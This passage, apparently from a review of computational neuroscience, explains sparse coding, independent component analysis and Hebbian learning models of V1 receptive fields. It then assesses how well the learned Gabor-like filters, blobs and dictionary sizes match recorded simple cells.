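The cost also has a probabilistic reading, which George Harpur and Richard Prager had pointed out and Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, developed. Suppose that nature makes an image by drawing each coefficient independently from a distribution P(a), adding up the weighted elements, and then adding Gaussian noise with variance σ_N² to each pixel. Let P(a) be proportional to exp(−βS(a)), where β controls how concentrated it is. This distribution is the prior, what one assumes about a coefficient before seeing the image. The negative log of the joint probability of image and coefficients is then

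−log P(I, a) = (1/2σ_N²) Σ [I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ) + constant

Multiplying by σ_N² gives the cost E, with λ = βσ_N² and σ set to 1. So the code with the lowest cost is the most probable code given the image. The penalty |a| corresponds to a double-exponential prior, and the penalty log(1 + a²) with β = 1 corresponds to a Cauchy prior, proportional to 1/(1 + a²). Both priors have a peak at zero and heavy tails, like the filter responses that Field and Daugman had measured. The penalty's weight λ increases with the noise variance σ_N², as it should, because small coefficients are more likely to reflect noise when images are noisier.

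For learning, the probabilistic view recommends something slightly different from the 1996 algorithm. The best dictionary is the one that makes the observed images most probable, and the probability of an image is an integral over all the codes that could have produced it:

P(I | φ) = ∫ P(I | a, φ) P(a) da

Nobody can compute this integral directly when there are many coefficients, so the 1996 algorithm replaces it with the highest value of the integrand. This is reasonable when the noise is low and the functions are smooth. But the highest value keeps rising as the elements get longer, so the algorithm has to control their lengths separately. Olshausen calls this separate control "rather ad hoc". He also tried a Gaussian spread of codes around the best one, but in preliminary tests it made no significant difference to the solution.

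The prior assumes the coefficients are independent, and its sharp peak gives each one low entropy, which connects sparse coding with Barlow's minimum-entropy codes. But the algorithm does nothing to enforce independence. Olshausen thought that perhaps no linear code could achieve it for natural images, and suggested priors that include dependence between coefficients.

### What the algorithm learned from photographs

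Olshausen and Field first checked that the algorithm could recover the components of artificial images. They then trained 192 elements on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Before training, they filtered the photographs with

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f whitens the images. Without it, the squared error would depend mostly on low frequencies, where natural images have most of their power. The exponential removes the highest frequencies, which carry artifacts of the square pixel grid.

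The elements started as random patterns. The algorithm updated them after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. The penalty was log(1 + x²), with σ² equal to the variance of the images and λ/σ set to 0.14.

Nearly all the resulting elements are localized, except for those at low frequencies. They are also oriented and tuned to different spatial scales, and together they cover the range of positions, orientations and scales. According to Olshausen and Field, no earlier learning algorithm had produced a complete set with all three properties of simple cells. The agreement with measured cells is fair but not exact:

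| | Learned elements | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial-frequency bandwidth (octaves) | 1.1 | about 1.5 |
| Aspect ratio (length/width) | 1.3 | about 2 |

Both averages for the learned elements have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the learned elements are shorter for their width than simple cells and more narrowly tuned to frequency.

Physiologists measure receptive fields rather than dictionary elements, so Olshausen and Field also mapped the model's units with single spots of light. A unit's receptive field can differ from its dictionary element when inference is nonlinear. In the three-element example, a spot on either pixel activates only that pixel's own element, so a spot map of the third element would be blank. That example is extreme because its dictionary contains the spots themselves. In the trained model, the maps closely resembled the elements, differing mainly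 because the penalty had made the units more selective.

Training also made the code sparser. With a reconstruction error of 10 percent of the image variance, the average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and the kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The penalty alone makes coefficients heavy-tailed, but the untrained elements used the same penalty, so the improvement comes from the shapes of the elements.

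It is less clear how overcomplete this dictionary was. It has fewer elements (192) than each patch has pixels (256), but the low-pass filter removes many of the patch's dimensions. Frequencies below 200 cycles per picture make up about 48 percent of those that a 512 × 512 image can contain. Keeping only those would leave about 123 dimensions per patch and make the dictionary about 1.6 times overcomplete. This estimate is rough because the filter fades out gradually instead of stopping at f₀.

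### Independent component analysis

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski learned similar filters using independent component analysis (ICA), whose criterion does not explicitly include sparseness. ICA assumes that each image x is a mixture x = As of independent sources s, and searches for a matrix of filters W whose outputs u = Wx recover those sources. If the search succeeds, W is the inverse of A, except for the order and scale of the sources, which remain unknown.

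Bell and Sejnowski find W by maximizing information. They pass each output through an S-shaped function g, which gives yᵢ = g(uᵢ) between 0 and 1, and adjust W to make the joint entropy of the y's as large as possible. In a network without noise, this also maximizes the information that the outputs carry about the input. For two outputs, the joint entropy is

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁; y₂)

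As in Laughlin's fly experiment, each output's entropy is largest when g is the cumulative distribution of u. If g matches each source's cumulative distribution, the joint entropy is largest when the outputs are independent, meaning their mutual information is zero.

The distributions of the sources are not known in advance, so Bell and Sejnowski used the logistic function, g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which suits heavy-tailed sources. Learning then stops when the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero for every pair of different outputs, whereas decorrelation requires only that the average of uᵢuⱼ be zero. Because y is a nonlinear function of u, the ICA condition also depends on higher-order statistics, including the alignment of phases that produces an edge.

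Bell and Sejnowski used independent component analysis (ICA) to train 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches first, so ICA only had to find roughly a rotation. Most of the filters were localized and oriented. The average kurtosis of the filter outputs was 10.04 for ICA, compared with 4.5 for ZCA and 3.74 for PCA, on a scale where a Gaussian scores 0. All three sets of filters decorrelate the same images, so the differences in kurtosis come from the choice of rotation.

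Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, with 4,212 calibrated photographs. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels. Their version of ICA looks for filters whose outputs have extreme kurtosis, because a sum of many independent variables tends toward a Gaussian, so a filter that mixes several sources gives a more Gaussian output than one that isolates a single source. The search could have found minima of kurtosis, but on these images it found only maxima, so sparseness was a result rather than an assumption. The filters matched the simple cells of macaque monkeys in several respects but were concentrated at the finest spatial scales.

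ICA also distinguishes filters from dictionary elements. A filter, a row of W, extracts a coefficient from an image, while a dictionary element, a column of A, is the pattern that the coefficient adds to the image. In Bell and Sejnowski's results, the filters were localized, but the elements looked like edges that extend across the patch. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf argue for comparing receptive fields with the filters. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they obtained localized elements at several scales, much like those of the 1996 paper. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two methods therefore came from differences in image preprocessing.

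### When the two methods agree

Olshausen showed that ICA and sparse coding solve the same problem under two conditions: there is no noise, and the dictionary is complete, with exactly as many linearly independent elements as the input has dimensions. Each image then has a single exact code, a = WI, and the integral over codes reduces to one point. The log-probability of an image becomes

log P(I | φ) = −β Σᵢ S(wᵢ · I) + log |det W| + constant

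where wᵢ is the i-th filter. Maximizing the average of this over images gives Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule, provided that g is the cumulative distribution of the sparse prior. The determinant keeps the filters from shrinking to zero, which would otherwise be the easiest way to reduce the penalty. The 1996 algorithm needs its rule about lengths for the same reason.

ICA and sparse coding treat noise differently even when the dictionary is complete. With only the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1), ICA gives the image (1, 0.05) the code (1, 0.05). Sparse coding with a penalty of 0.1 gives (0.9, 0), because coding the faint second pixel would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Bell and Sejnowski object to treating weak components as noise, because sharp edges contain many weak, high-frequency components and nothing in the statistics of an image marks a component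 as unimportant. In sparse coding, the researcher has to choose the penalty λ, which determines how weak a component must be to be dropped.

Overcompleteness makes a larger difference. With the third element back in the dictionary, the image (1, 1) has infinitely many exact codes, (1 − t, 1 − t, t√2) for any t, so inverting the dictionary matrix can't determine which to use. The absolute-value penalty is lowest at t = 1, which again uses only the third element. Inference therefore has to be nonlinear even without noise. Standard ICA avoids this problem by using no more filters than dimensions, and any extra outputs drop out.

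Van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran ICA separately on different series of photographs. The filters from a waterside landscape with grass and reeds differed clearly from those from inside a wood, although the two sets of pictures did not look very different. This suggests that a varied collection of scenes has more independent components than a single patch has dimensions, which is a reason to use an overcomplete dictionary. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, add the statistical argument that an overcomplete dictionary can approximate the distribution of the data more closely. The large surplus of cells in V1 also suggests an overcomplete dictionary, although van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought that cells tuned to different speeds of motion might account for part of the surplus.

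## Do Gabor-like filters confirm sparse coding?

The best-known argument for sparse coding in the visual cortex is that an algorithm that optimizes sparseness on natural images learns Gabor-like filters, and simple cells in V1 have Gabor-like receptive fields, so V1 optimizes sparseness.

Both premises are roughly true, given Olshausen and Field's 1996 results. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because V1 could have acquired these filters in some other way. At most, the premises make it more probable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that V1 optimizes sparseness change by the factor

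P(Gabor-like filters | V1 optimizes sparseness) / P(Gabor-like filters | it does not)

Suppose the probability of finding Gabor-like filters is 0.9 if sparse coding is correct. If the probability is only 0.1 under the rival theories taken together, finding the filters raises the odds in favor of sparse coding ninefold. If it is also 0.9 under the rivals, finding them leaves the odds unchanged. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many plausible rivals predict the same filters.

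### One learning rule behind several theories

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, argue that many of the competing theories use the same algorithm. A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Let x be the inputs to a neuron, w its synaptic weights, and y = g(wᵀx) its firing rate, where g is the neuron's response curve. In most Hebbian models, the weights change in proportion to the input and to some function h of the firing rate:

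Δw ∝ x · h(g(wᵀx)) = x · f(wᵀx)

Only the combined function f matters for learning, and the models differ in whether the nonlinearity comes from g, from h or from both.

| Model | Response curve g | Plasticity function h |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (one neuron) | zero or weak for small inputs | y |
| ICA | linear | nonlinear, such as y³ |
| BCM | S-shaped | y(y − θ) |
| Triplet STDP | zero below a threshold, then linear | y² − by |

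The last two are models of synapses rather than of good codes. BCM, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, strengthens active synapses when the neuron fires above a threshold θ and weakens them when it fires below. The threshold follows the average of y². In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the change depends on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons that the synapse connects. Jean-Pascal Pfister and Gerstner's 2006 triplet version fits plasticity data from visual cortex and reduces to the formula in the table when one considers only firing rates.

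Sparse coding with a single element reduces to nonlinear Hebbian learning. If the element w has length 1, the coefficient y is nonnegative and the penalty is λy, then the best coefficient is y = wᵀx − λ, or zero if that is negative. The learning rule from the previous section moves w by y times the residual, which is y(x − wy) = xy − wy². The second term only changes the length of w, which the algorithm holds fixed. This leaves Δw ∝ x · g(wᵀx), the nonlinear Hebbian rule. With several neurons, x is replaced by what is left of the image after subtracting the other neurons' contributions. In their network simulations, Brito and Gerstner leave this subtraction out of the weight update. They admit that they have no theoretical justification for this, but report that it makes no qualitative difference to the filters.

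### Why whitened images favor oriented filters

A rule of this form moves the weights toward values that maximize the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. On whitened images, wᵀx has the same variance for every w of length 1, so the filter that the rule learns depends on other features of the distribution of wᵀx. Localized, oriented filters produce the outputs with the heaviest tails.

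With f(u) = u³, for example, F(u) = u⁴/4. At variance 1, the average of F is 0.75 for a Gaussian variable and 1.5 for a double-exponential one, so the rule selects the heavier tails. With f(u) = u, the average is 0.5 for both, so the rule does not distinguish between them. With f(u) = −u³, the rule selects the lightest tails, which on whitened images belong to patterns that look random.

Brito and Gerstner computed the average of F for five candidate patterns: a random one, a round center-surround filter, two gratings that fill the patch, and a Gabor filter. They used the functions f from five common models, including three versions of sparse coding, and the Gabor filter scored highest with all five. They also trained neurons with ten functions, and seven of these produced localized, oriented filters. The exceptions were the linear function and two symmetric ones, for which f(u) = f(−u).

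The result still depends on f. If a function leads to the heaviest tails, its negative leads to the lightest, so roughly half of all functions are unsuitable. Even the function derived from triplet STDP works only if its threshold for strengthening synapses is not too high. But finding oriented filters shows only that f belongs to the suitable half.

These results also show that Gabor-like fields can be learned without an overcomplete dictionary or sparse activity across a network. A single neuron trained on 16 × 16 patches learned a localized, oriented field, although one neuron can't form an overcomplete dictionary and had no others to compete with. Neurons trained alone mostly settled on horizontal or vertical orientations, whereas 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another covered all positions and orientations. So a Gabor-like receptive field is some evidence that learning favors heavy-tailed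 features, but little evidence about how many neurons are active at once.

### When the input is not white

The argument above holds only if the input has equal variance in all directions. Olshausen and Field's filter whitens these photographs only approximately. When Brito and Gerstner used it, small networks learned patterns that extended over most of the patch, like principal components. Localized filters appeared in a network of 1,000 neurons, where competition pushed neurons away from the directions of largest variance. So whether overcompleteness matters can depend on the preprocessing.

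Since the input to V1 is probably not perfectly white, this was a weakness in the claim that nonlinear Hebbian learning is enough. De Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, addressed it with a variant of BCM:

Δw ∝ x y² − θ x y

The first term strengthens synapses, and the second weakens them by an amount linear in both input and output. The average of xy, the product of input and output, depends on the input covariances, which drive ordinary Hebbian learning toward principal components. The second term cancels their influence. For a neuron whose response is linear above zero, the rule maximizes the average of (y/σ)³, where σ is the root-mean-square output. Dividing by σ makes the scale of the output irrelevant, so the rule has the same optima, up to a change of coordinates, whether or not the images are whitened.

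De Brito and Gerstner simulated spiking neurons with triplet STDP, and single neurons learned localized fields from correlated image patches without whitening or inhibition from neighbors. When they replaced the linear weakening of synapses with weakening that depends on a synapse's strength and not on its input, every neuron learned a field that covered the whole patch. The model needs inputs with their average removed, and θ, which tracks the neuron's firing, has to adapt faster than the weights. They say it is unclear whether neurons can track their firing that quickly.

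### Other algorithms, other objectives

Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared five algorithms on whitened patches from ten outdoor photographs. The algorithms were ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic network with one hidden layer) and K-means, which sorts patches into clusters. All five learned localized, bandpass filters that broadly matched macaque simple cells in bandwidth, length and aspect ratio. But none matched the cells' preferred spatial frequencies or produced the blob-like fields, with a single excitatory region, that some cells have.

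The agreement extended to other senses. For touch, volunteers in latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, which marked the points of contact. From 1,248 grasps, the algorithms learned receptive fields confined to single fingers, as in the part of the cortex that handles touch. They also reproduced several broad properties of auditory cortex.

The five algorithms are not fully independent tests, because Saxe and colleagues chose methods that learn sparse representations and were already known to produce Gabor-like filters. They attribute the agreement between the algorithms to this shared sparsity. They also trained about 60,000 models and kept the settings that best fitted the physiology, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't show whether the codes are efficient.

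Supervised networks are a better test because their objective is different. AlexNet (2012) was trained to label photographs, with no penalty for active units in its first layer. According to *GaborNet* (2019), most of the 96 filters in that layer are Gabor-like. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes oriented edge filters and blobs of color as typical of the first layer of networks trained on natural images. As with sparse coding, the filters also depend on how the input is processed before it reaches the layer. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports that a first layer learned only sharply oriented filters when a pre-filtering layer came before it, and a mix of oriented and round filters when there was none.

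Daniel Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, reads the supervised results as support for sparseness. In his view, natural scenes have a sparse structure, so a system that learns almost any task from them will end up with a sparse code even if it isn't trained to be sparse. He may be right, but filter shapes can't establish this without measurements of how sparsely the units respond. His view also weakens the original argument, because if sparseness is a by-product of learning almost any task, a sparse code in V1 would not show that V1 optimizes sparseness.

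Some rival explanations don't require natural images. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites work by Ralph Linsker from 1986 in which a network learned such filters from random noise, which suggests that they come from the architecture rather than the images. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (2014) used an objective that favors slowly changing outputs and trained on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before the eyes open. Most of the resulting units were selective for a grating's orientation but tolerated shifts in its position, as complex cells do.

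### How much do oriented filters save?

If V1 has oriented filters because they reduce redundancy, they should reduce it by a worthwhile amount. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much better ICA's oriented filters are than filters that only decorrelate. Their main measure was multi-information, the term for dependence in Atick's formula for redundancy. It equals the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy of many variables is very hard to estimate, but they didn't need to estimate it because they scaled every set of filters to have determinant 1, which makes the joint entropy the same for every set. The difference in multi-information between two sets is then the difference in the summed entropies of their outputs.

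Their baseline was random whitening, which decorrelates the pixels and then applies a random rotation. They used about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, in gray and in color, from a collection of photographs. Earlier researchers had reported that ICA's advantage over PCA exceeded 100 percent on the same collection. The table shows the reduction in multi-information, in bits per component.

| Comparison | Gray | Color |
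|---|---|---|
| Random whitening over raw pixels | 3.125 | 4.069 |
| PCA over random whitening | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| ICA over random whitening | 0.077 | 0.135 |

ICA's extra gain is 2.39 percent of its total reduction for gray images and 3.20 percent for color. Larger patches gave similar percentages. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier figure or determine where it came from.

They also fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast. Rotating the filters makes no difference to this model, so their shapes are irrelevant. It has only two parameters, yet on gray images it improved on random whitening by 0.29 bits per component, compared with 0.09 for ICA. Much of the structure that remains after whitening is therefore shared variation in contrast, which normalization handles better than oriented linear filters.

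The rate-distortion test measures how many bits a code needs for a given error in the reconstructed image. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded each coefficient to a fixed step size, then measured the entropy of the rounded values and the squared error in the pixels. PCA with elements of equal length did best, needing up to 1 bit less per component than ICA with elements of equal length for the same error. PCA needs fewer bits because its elements are at right angles, so rounding divides the space of images into small cubic cells. ICA's elements are not at right angles, so its cells are slanted, and points in a slanted cell lie farther from its center on average than points in a cube of the same volume.

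A small share of the redundancy may still be important, because edges depend on the statistics that decorrelation ignores and squared pixel error is a poor measure of what an animal needs to see. But Eichhorn and colleagues report that patches generated from the ICA model look no more like natural images than those from random whitening. A more serious limit is that they tested a complete set of linear filters, whereas Olshausen and Field used an overcomplete dictionary with nonlinear inference. Lewicki and Olshausen had reported that learned dictionaries improve on traditional ones by 15 to 20 percent, but they used bandpass-filtered images, which had already lost much of their pairwise correlation, so that figure isn't comparable with Eichhorn and colleagues' results either.

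The small gain is compatible with Brito and Gerstner's results, because an objective can reliably peak at oriented filters even if other filters score almost as well. But such a small gain makes redundancy reduction a weaker explanation for orientation selectivity. Another factor that varies more with filter shape, such as wiring length, could easily outweigh a 3 percent gain.

### What the agreement supports

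Defenders of efficient coding can reply that the convergence supports their view. If many different learning methods produce the same filters, the filters probably reflect the structure of natural images, and a visual system adapted to those images should have them too. Brito and Gerstner likewise conclude that image statistics constrain receptive fields much more than the details of a model do, though the evidence does not settle which objective is correct.

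This reply seems right about adaptation but less so about efficiency. The convergence makes it plausible that V1's filters are fitted to natural images, though the results with noise and retinal waves leave other explanations possible. The convergence does not show that the filters were selected because they carry information efficiently, and the measured gains in efficiency are small for linear filters.

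### Observations that separate the theories

Rearing experiments can test whether experience shapes the filters. In one experiment, kittens wore goggles that let through mainly one orientation, and their visual cortex came to overrepresent it. Saxe and colleagues trained five algorithms on a mixture of normal and goggle-filtered images, and all five also overrepresented that orientation. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to abnormal visual input. Such results count against theories in which the filters are fixed before birth, but they do little to identify the objective, because all five of Saxe's algorithms produced the same effect.

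The units' responses distinguish the models better than their filters do. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compares a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder whose nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, and sparse coding. All three learned Gabor-like filters from a million image patches, but the sparse coding units were more selective for the orientation of gratings because they compete to explain the image. Some macaque V1 cells are also more selective than either autoencoder seems able to match. But in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023), the distribution of orientation tuning in several sparse coding models peaked at the sharp end, whereas macaque cells were spread more evenly from sharp to broad.

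Explaining away offers a more direct test. If V1 performs sparse inference, a cell's response can fall when the image changes, even if the cell's own filter output stays the same. Independent filters would not produce this fall, although other forms of inhibition might. The full distribution of receptive field shapes is also a sharper test than their general resemblance to Gabor functions, but Brito and Gerstner warn that network size and preprocessing can change the shapes more than the choice of model does.

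## How well do learned dictionaries match V1?

Learned filters and simple cells are both "Gabor-like", but that description leaves room for large differences. A Gabor function can have one stripe or many, and the stripes can be short or long. To compare shapes, researchers fit a Gabor function to each receptive field and reduce the fit to two numbers:

nx = σₓ · f and ny = σᵧ · f

As in the Gabor formula, σₓ measures the field's size across the stripes and σᵧ its size along them, so multiplying either by the frequency gives a size in cycles. A field with 4 cycles per degree and a σₓ of 0.1 degrees has an nx of 0.4, as does one with 2 cycles per degree and a σₓ of 0.2 degrees. Moving, rotating or enlarging a field leaves both numbers unchanged, so one can compare filters measured in pixels with cells measured in degrees.

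When nx is small, the window is too narrow for the stripes to repeat. The table shows this for a field with a bright bar in the middle, giving the peak strength of the neighboring stripes as a percentage of the bar's.

| nx | Dark stripes on either side | Next bright stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 16 |

If nx and ny are both small, the field is a round blob that responds to almost any orientation and to all low spatial frequencies. A field with large values of both has several long stripes and is narrowly tuned.

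### The missing blobs

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared learned dictionaries with simple cells in macaque V1. He showed anesthetized monkeys a rapid random sequence of gratings and measured how strongly each grating's appearance correlated with a cell's firing a few tens of milliseconds later. Any pattern is a sum of gratings, so adding up the gratings, weighted by these correlations, gives a map of the receptive field. Small eye movements can ruin this map. For a cell tuned to 4 cycles per degree, a shift of a thirtieth of a degree moves the stripes by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach therefore discarded 37 of his 107 measurements, leaving 70 cells.

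Gabor functions fitted most of the maps well. The cells formed a band in the plane of nx and ny. The two numbers rose together along this band, from blob-shaped fields near the origin to fields with several elongated stripes.

Ringach compared the cells with ICA filters from van Hateren and his colleagues and receptive fields from a later version of Olshausen's sparse coding network. The ICA filters all had nearly the same shape. The sparse coding fields varied more in shape, but most of them, like the ICA filters, had a larger nx than the cells, so they had too many stripes. Neither model produced many blob-shaped receptive fields, which are common in monkey V1.

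The 1996 averages already showed the excess of stripes. With bandwidth measured at half the peak amplitude, the average of about 1.1 octaves for Olshausen and Field's learned elements corresponds to an nx of 0.5, and the simple cells' 1.5 octaves correspond to an nx of about 0.4. The missing blobs are a more serious problem, because the absence of a whole class of cells may not be apparent from an average. Saxe and colleagues' five algorithms did not produce blobs either.

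The models matched V1 better on phase. The receptive fields of Ringach's cells clustered into two types, those symmetric about their center and those with a bright half and a dark half, and the narrowly tuned cells tended to have the second type. The sparse coding fields had the same tendency. Earlier studies in cats had found all phases about equally often, so the clustering may depend on species or method.

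One might suspect that the mismatch arose because Ringach compared cells with dictionary elements, which need not look like receptive fields. But he used filters in both cases, and he also derived how they relate to the elements in sparse coding. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the elements. When the stimulus is weak, symmetric noise, all coefficients stay near zero, where a smooth penalty such as log(1 + a²) is almost quadratic. Inference is then nearly linear, and the receptive fields are approximately the rows of

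(ΦᵀΦ + κ·1)⁻¹ Φᵀ

where 1 is the identity matrix and κ depends on the curvature of the penalty at zero. With κ = 0.1, these predicted fields had a correlation of 0.89 with those that Olshausen had obtained by simulating a mapping experiment. The approximation doesn't hold for the penalty |a|, which has a corner at zero.

Ringach did not think his data refuted efficient coding, because the predicted shapes depend on the training images, the preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these thoroughly. He offered his measurements as a benchmark, and several groups then changed the model to try to match them.

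### Limiting the number of active units

Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer changed the penalty in 2007. The usual penalties depend on how large the coefficients are. Under |a|, four coefficients of 0.25 cost as much as one coefficient of 1, so a code can be cheap while using many weak elements. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price for every active unit:

E = ½ Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ yᵢ

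Here yᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if not. The four weak coefficients now incur four times the total penalty of the single strong one. This is called "hard" sparseness, in contrast to "soft" sparseness, which limits average activity.

Once the active units are chosen, the best coefficients minimize the squared error, with no shrinkage. In the earlier two-pixel example, the third element alone reconstructs the image (1, 1) exactly with a coefficient of 1.414, giving an objective of 0.1 if λ is 0.1. The first two elements together also reconstruct it exactly, but with an objective of 0.2. With the penalty |a|, the objectives were 0.136 and 0.190, so the hard penalty gives a larger advantage to an element that can account for a structure by itself. Choosing the active set is difficult because N units have 2ᴺ possible sets. Rehn and Sommer used an approximation that requires only each unit's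 match with the image and the overlaps between pairs of units.

They plotted the learned shapes on Ringach's axes and reported that the model accurately predicts the distribution in cats and monkeys, including its diversity. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, agreed that hard sparseness better reflects the variety in V1. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* also found that the thresholding produced by the absolute-value penalty is far from optimal compared with penalties that come closer to counting active units.

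### Modeling occlusion

Standard sparse coding adds its elements together, but in a real scene nearer objects hide farther ones, as when one branch crosses another. In *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) asked whether this difference could account for the blobs, which they call globular fields.

Bornschein and colleagues compared two models that differ only in how elements combine. In both, each element is either present or absent, with no graded coefficient. The linear model adds the values of the active elements at each pixel. The occlusive model uses only the value with the largest magnitude, which only approximates occlusion because the model does not represent depth. Both models learn the elements, the noise level and the average number of active elements from the images, so the sparsity does not have to be set by hand. Bornschein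 and colleagues also trained a standard sparse coding model with graded coefficients and the penalty |a|.

All three models learned many Gabor-like fields. The occlusive model had by far the highest share of globular fields, followed by the linear model with on-off units and then standard sparse coding. The occlusive model's share depended little on the number of elements.

The recorded shares in three species were much higher than the linear models predicted and tended to be somewhat lower than the occlusive model predicted. The three shares measure slightly different things. For macaques, Bornschein and colleagues reclassified Ringach's recordings with the procedure they used for the models. For ferrets, they took the published share of center-surround fields, and for mice, the share of cells with a single region.

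They attribute the difference to a linear model's ability to build a blob from Gabor functions. If a vertical and a horizontal bar each have a value of 1 along the bar and −0.6 in the dark stripes beside it, they sum to 2 where they cross, but only to 0.4 a little farther along either bar, where it passes through the other's dark stripe. This makes a bright spot in the middle, and halving both coefficients gives it an ordinary brightness, so a standard linear model doesn't need a separate element for spots. With on-off units the coefficients can't be halved, so the spot comes out too bright and a learned blob becomes somewhat useful. Under the occlusive rule, the crossing and the arms both have a value of 1, so the bars never produce a spot and the model has to learn one.

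The occlusive code was also sparser. In one comparison, it used an average of four to five active units per patch, while the linear model used seven to eight. The occlusive code often used a globular element for a corner or the end of a branch. But it reproduced the images less accurately. On four example patches, its normalized errors were between 0.42 and 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the linear on-off model and 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding.

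Occlusion may not fully explain the better fit. Among the non-globular fields, both on-off models, with and without occlusion, overlapped more with the macaque cells than ICA and standard sparse coding did. Bornschein and colleagues take this as possible evidence that neurons code components more discretely. In *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding*, Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues (2015) later combined the maximum rule with coefficients that are either exactly zero or vary in strength. They also report image components consistent with recordings, so the occlusive approach does not depend on strictly on-off units.

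### Enlarging the dictionary

Olshausen and colleagues kept the linear model and the penalty |a| but made the dictionary larger. After filtering, their 16 × 16 patches had about 100 independent dimensions. By that count, the 1996 dictionary, with 192 elements, was about twice overcomplete.

With 100 elements, the dictionary contained Gabor-like shapes, which clustered around a frequency bandwidth of 1.5 octaves and an orientation bandwidth of 40 degrees. Olshausen and colleagues then trained dictionaries that were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, each with 10, 5 or 1 percent of the coefficients active. As either the size or the sparsity increased, the single cluster broke up. When the dictionary was 10 times overcomplete and 1 percent of the coefficients were active, its 1,024 elements formed three families: long ridges, unoriented blobs of various sizes, and gratings. The smallest blobs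 covered the patch evenly, and the ridges covered all positions and orientations without obvious gaps, but the gratings covered their range only sparsely.

The blobs probably represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines. In a linear code, a blob would respond to any edge that passed through it, but in sparse coding a ridge fits the edge better and represents it instead, so the blob stays inactive. An active blob therefore indicates something other than a straight edge.

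This repair requires the least change to the theory, but the evidence that it matches V1 is the weakest. Olshausen and colleagues plotted bandwidths for the learned elements but did not compare them with the distribution of recorded cells. The learned elements include blobs, which the earlier dictionaries lacked, but a match also requires the right proportions of blobs, ridges and gratings. The dictionary with the clearest families also described the images rather coarsely, with a signal-to-noise ratio of a little over 8 decibels, or an error of about 15 percent of the image variance.

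### How overcomplete is V1?

Whether a tenfold dictionary is realistic depends on how many cells V1 has per thalamic cell, and published ratios disagree. Braun's figure is about 40 to 1, while another widely repeated figure is at least 200 to 1.

Estimates of the ratio of V1 neurons to LGN fibers differ partly because they count different neurons. LGN fibers end mainly in layer 4, one of the six layers of the cortex, and most cells in the other layers receive their input from cortical neurons. The ratio is therefore much lower for layer 4 alone than for the whole of V1. It also depends on whether the count includes inhibitory neurons and complex cells, which don't correspond to elements in the usual models. The ratio varies across the visual field too, so an estimate for the center of gaze can differ from an average over all of V1.

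Even an accurate ratio of V1 to LGN cells would not give the overcompleteness of a dictionary for still, one-eyed image patches, because V1 cells also differ in their preferred direction of motion and in how they combine the two eyes' signals. Suppose, for illustration, that V1 has 200 cells per LGN cell, that a fifth of them are simple cells, and that each spatial shape comes in four versions for different kinds of motion and depth. That leaves 10 distinct spatial filters per LGN cell. But neighboring LGN cells carry partly the same signals, so the input has fewer effective dimensions than cells, which raises the ratio. Tenfold overcompleteness is compatible with the anatomy, but so are values several times smaller or larger.

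### What extra elements buy and cost

A larger dictionary can have elements for less common structures, so each image patch needs fewer elements. In both of Bornschein and colleagues' on-off models, the average number of active elements fell as the dictionary grew. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) found that dictionaries that are about ten times overcomplete describe images with a lower sum of absolute coefficients than smaller dictionaries do at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Their coefficients, ranked from largest to smallest, also fall off faster.

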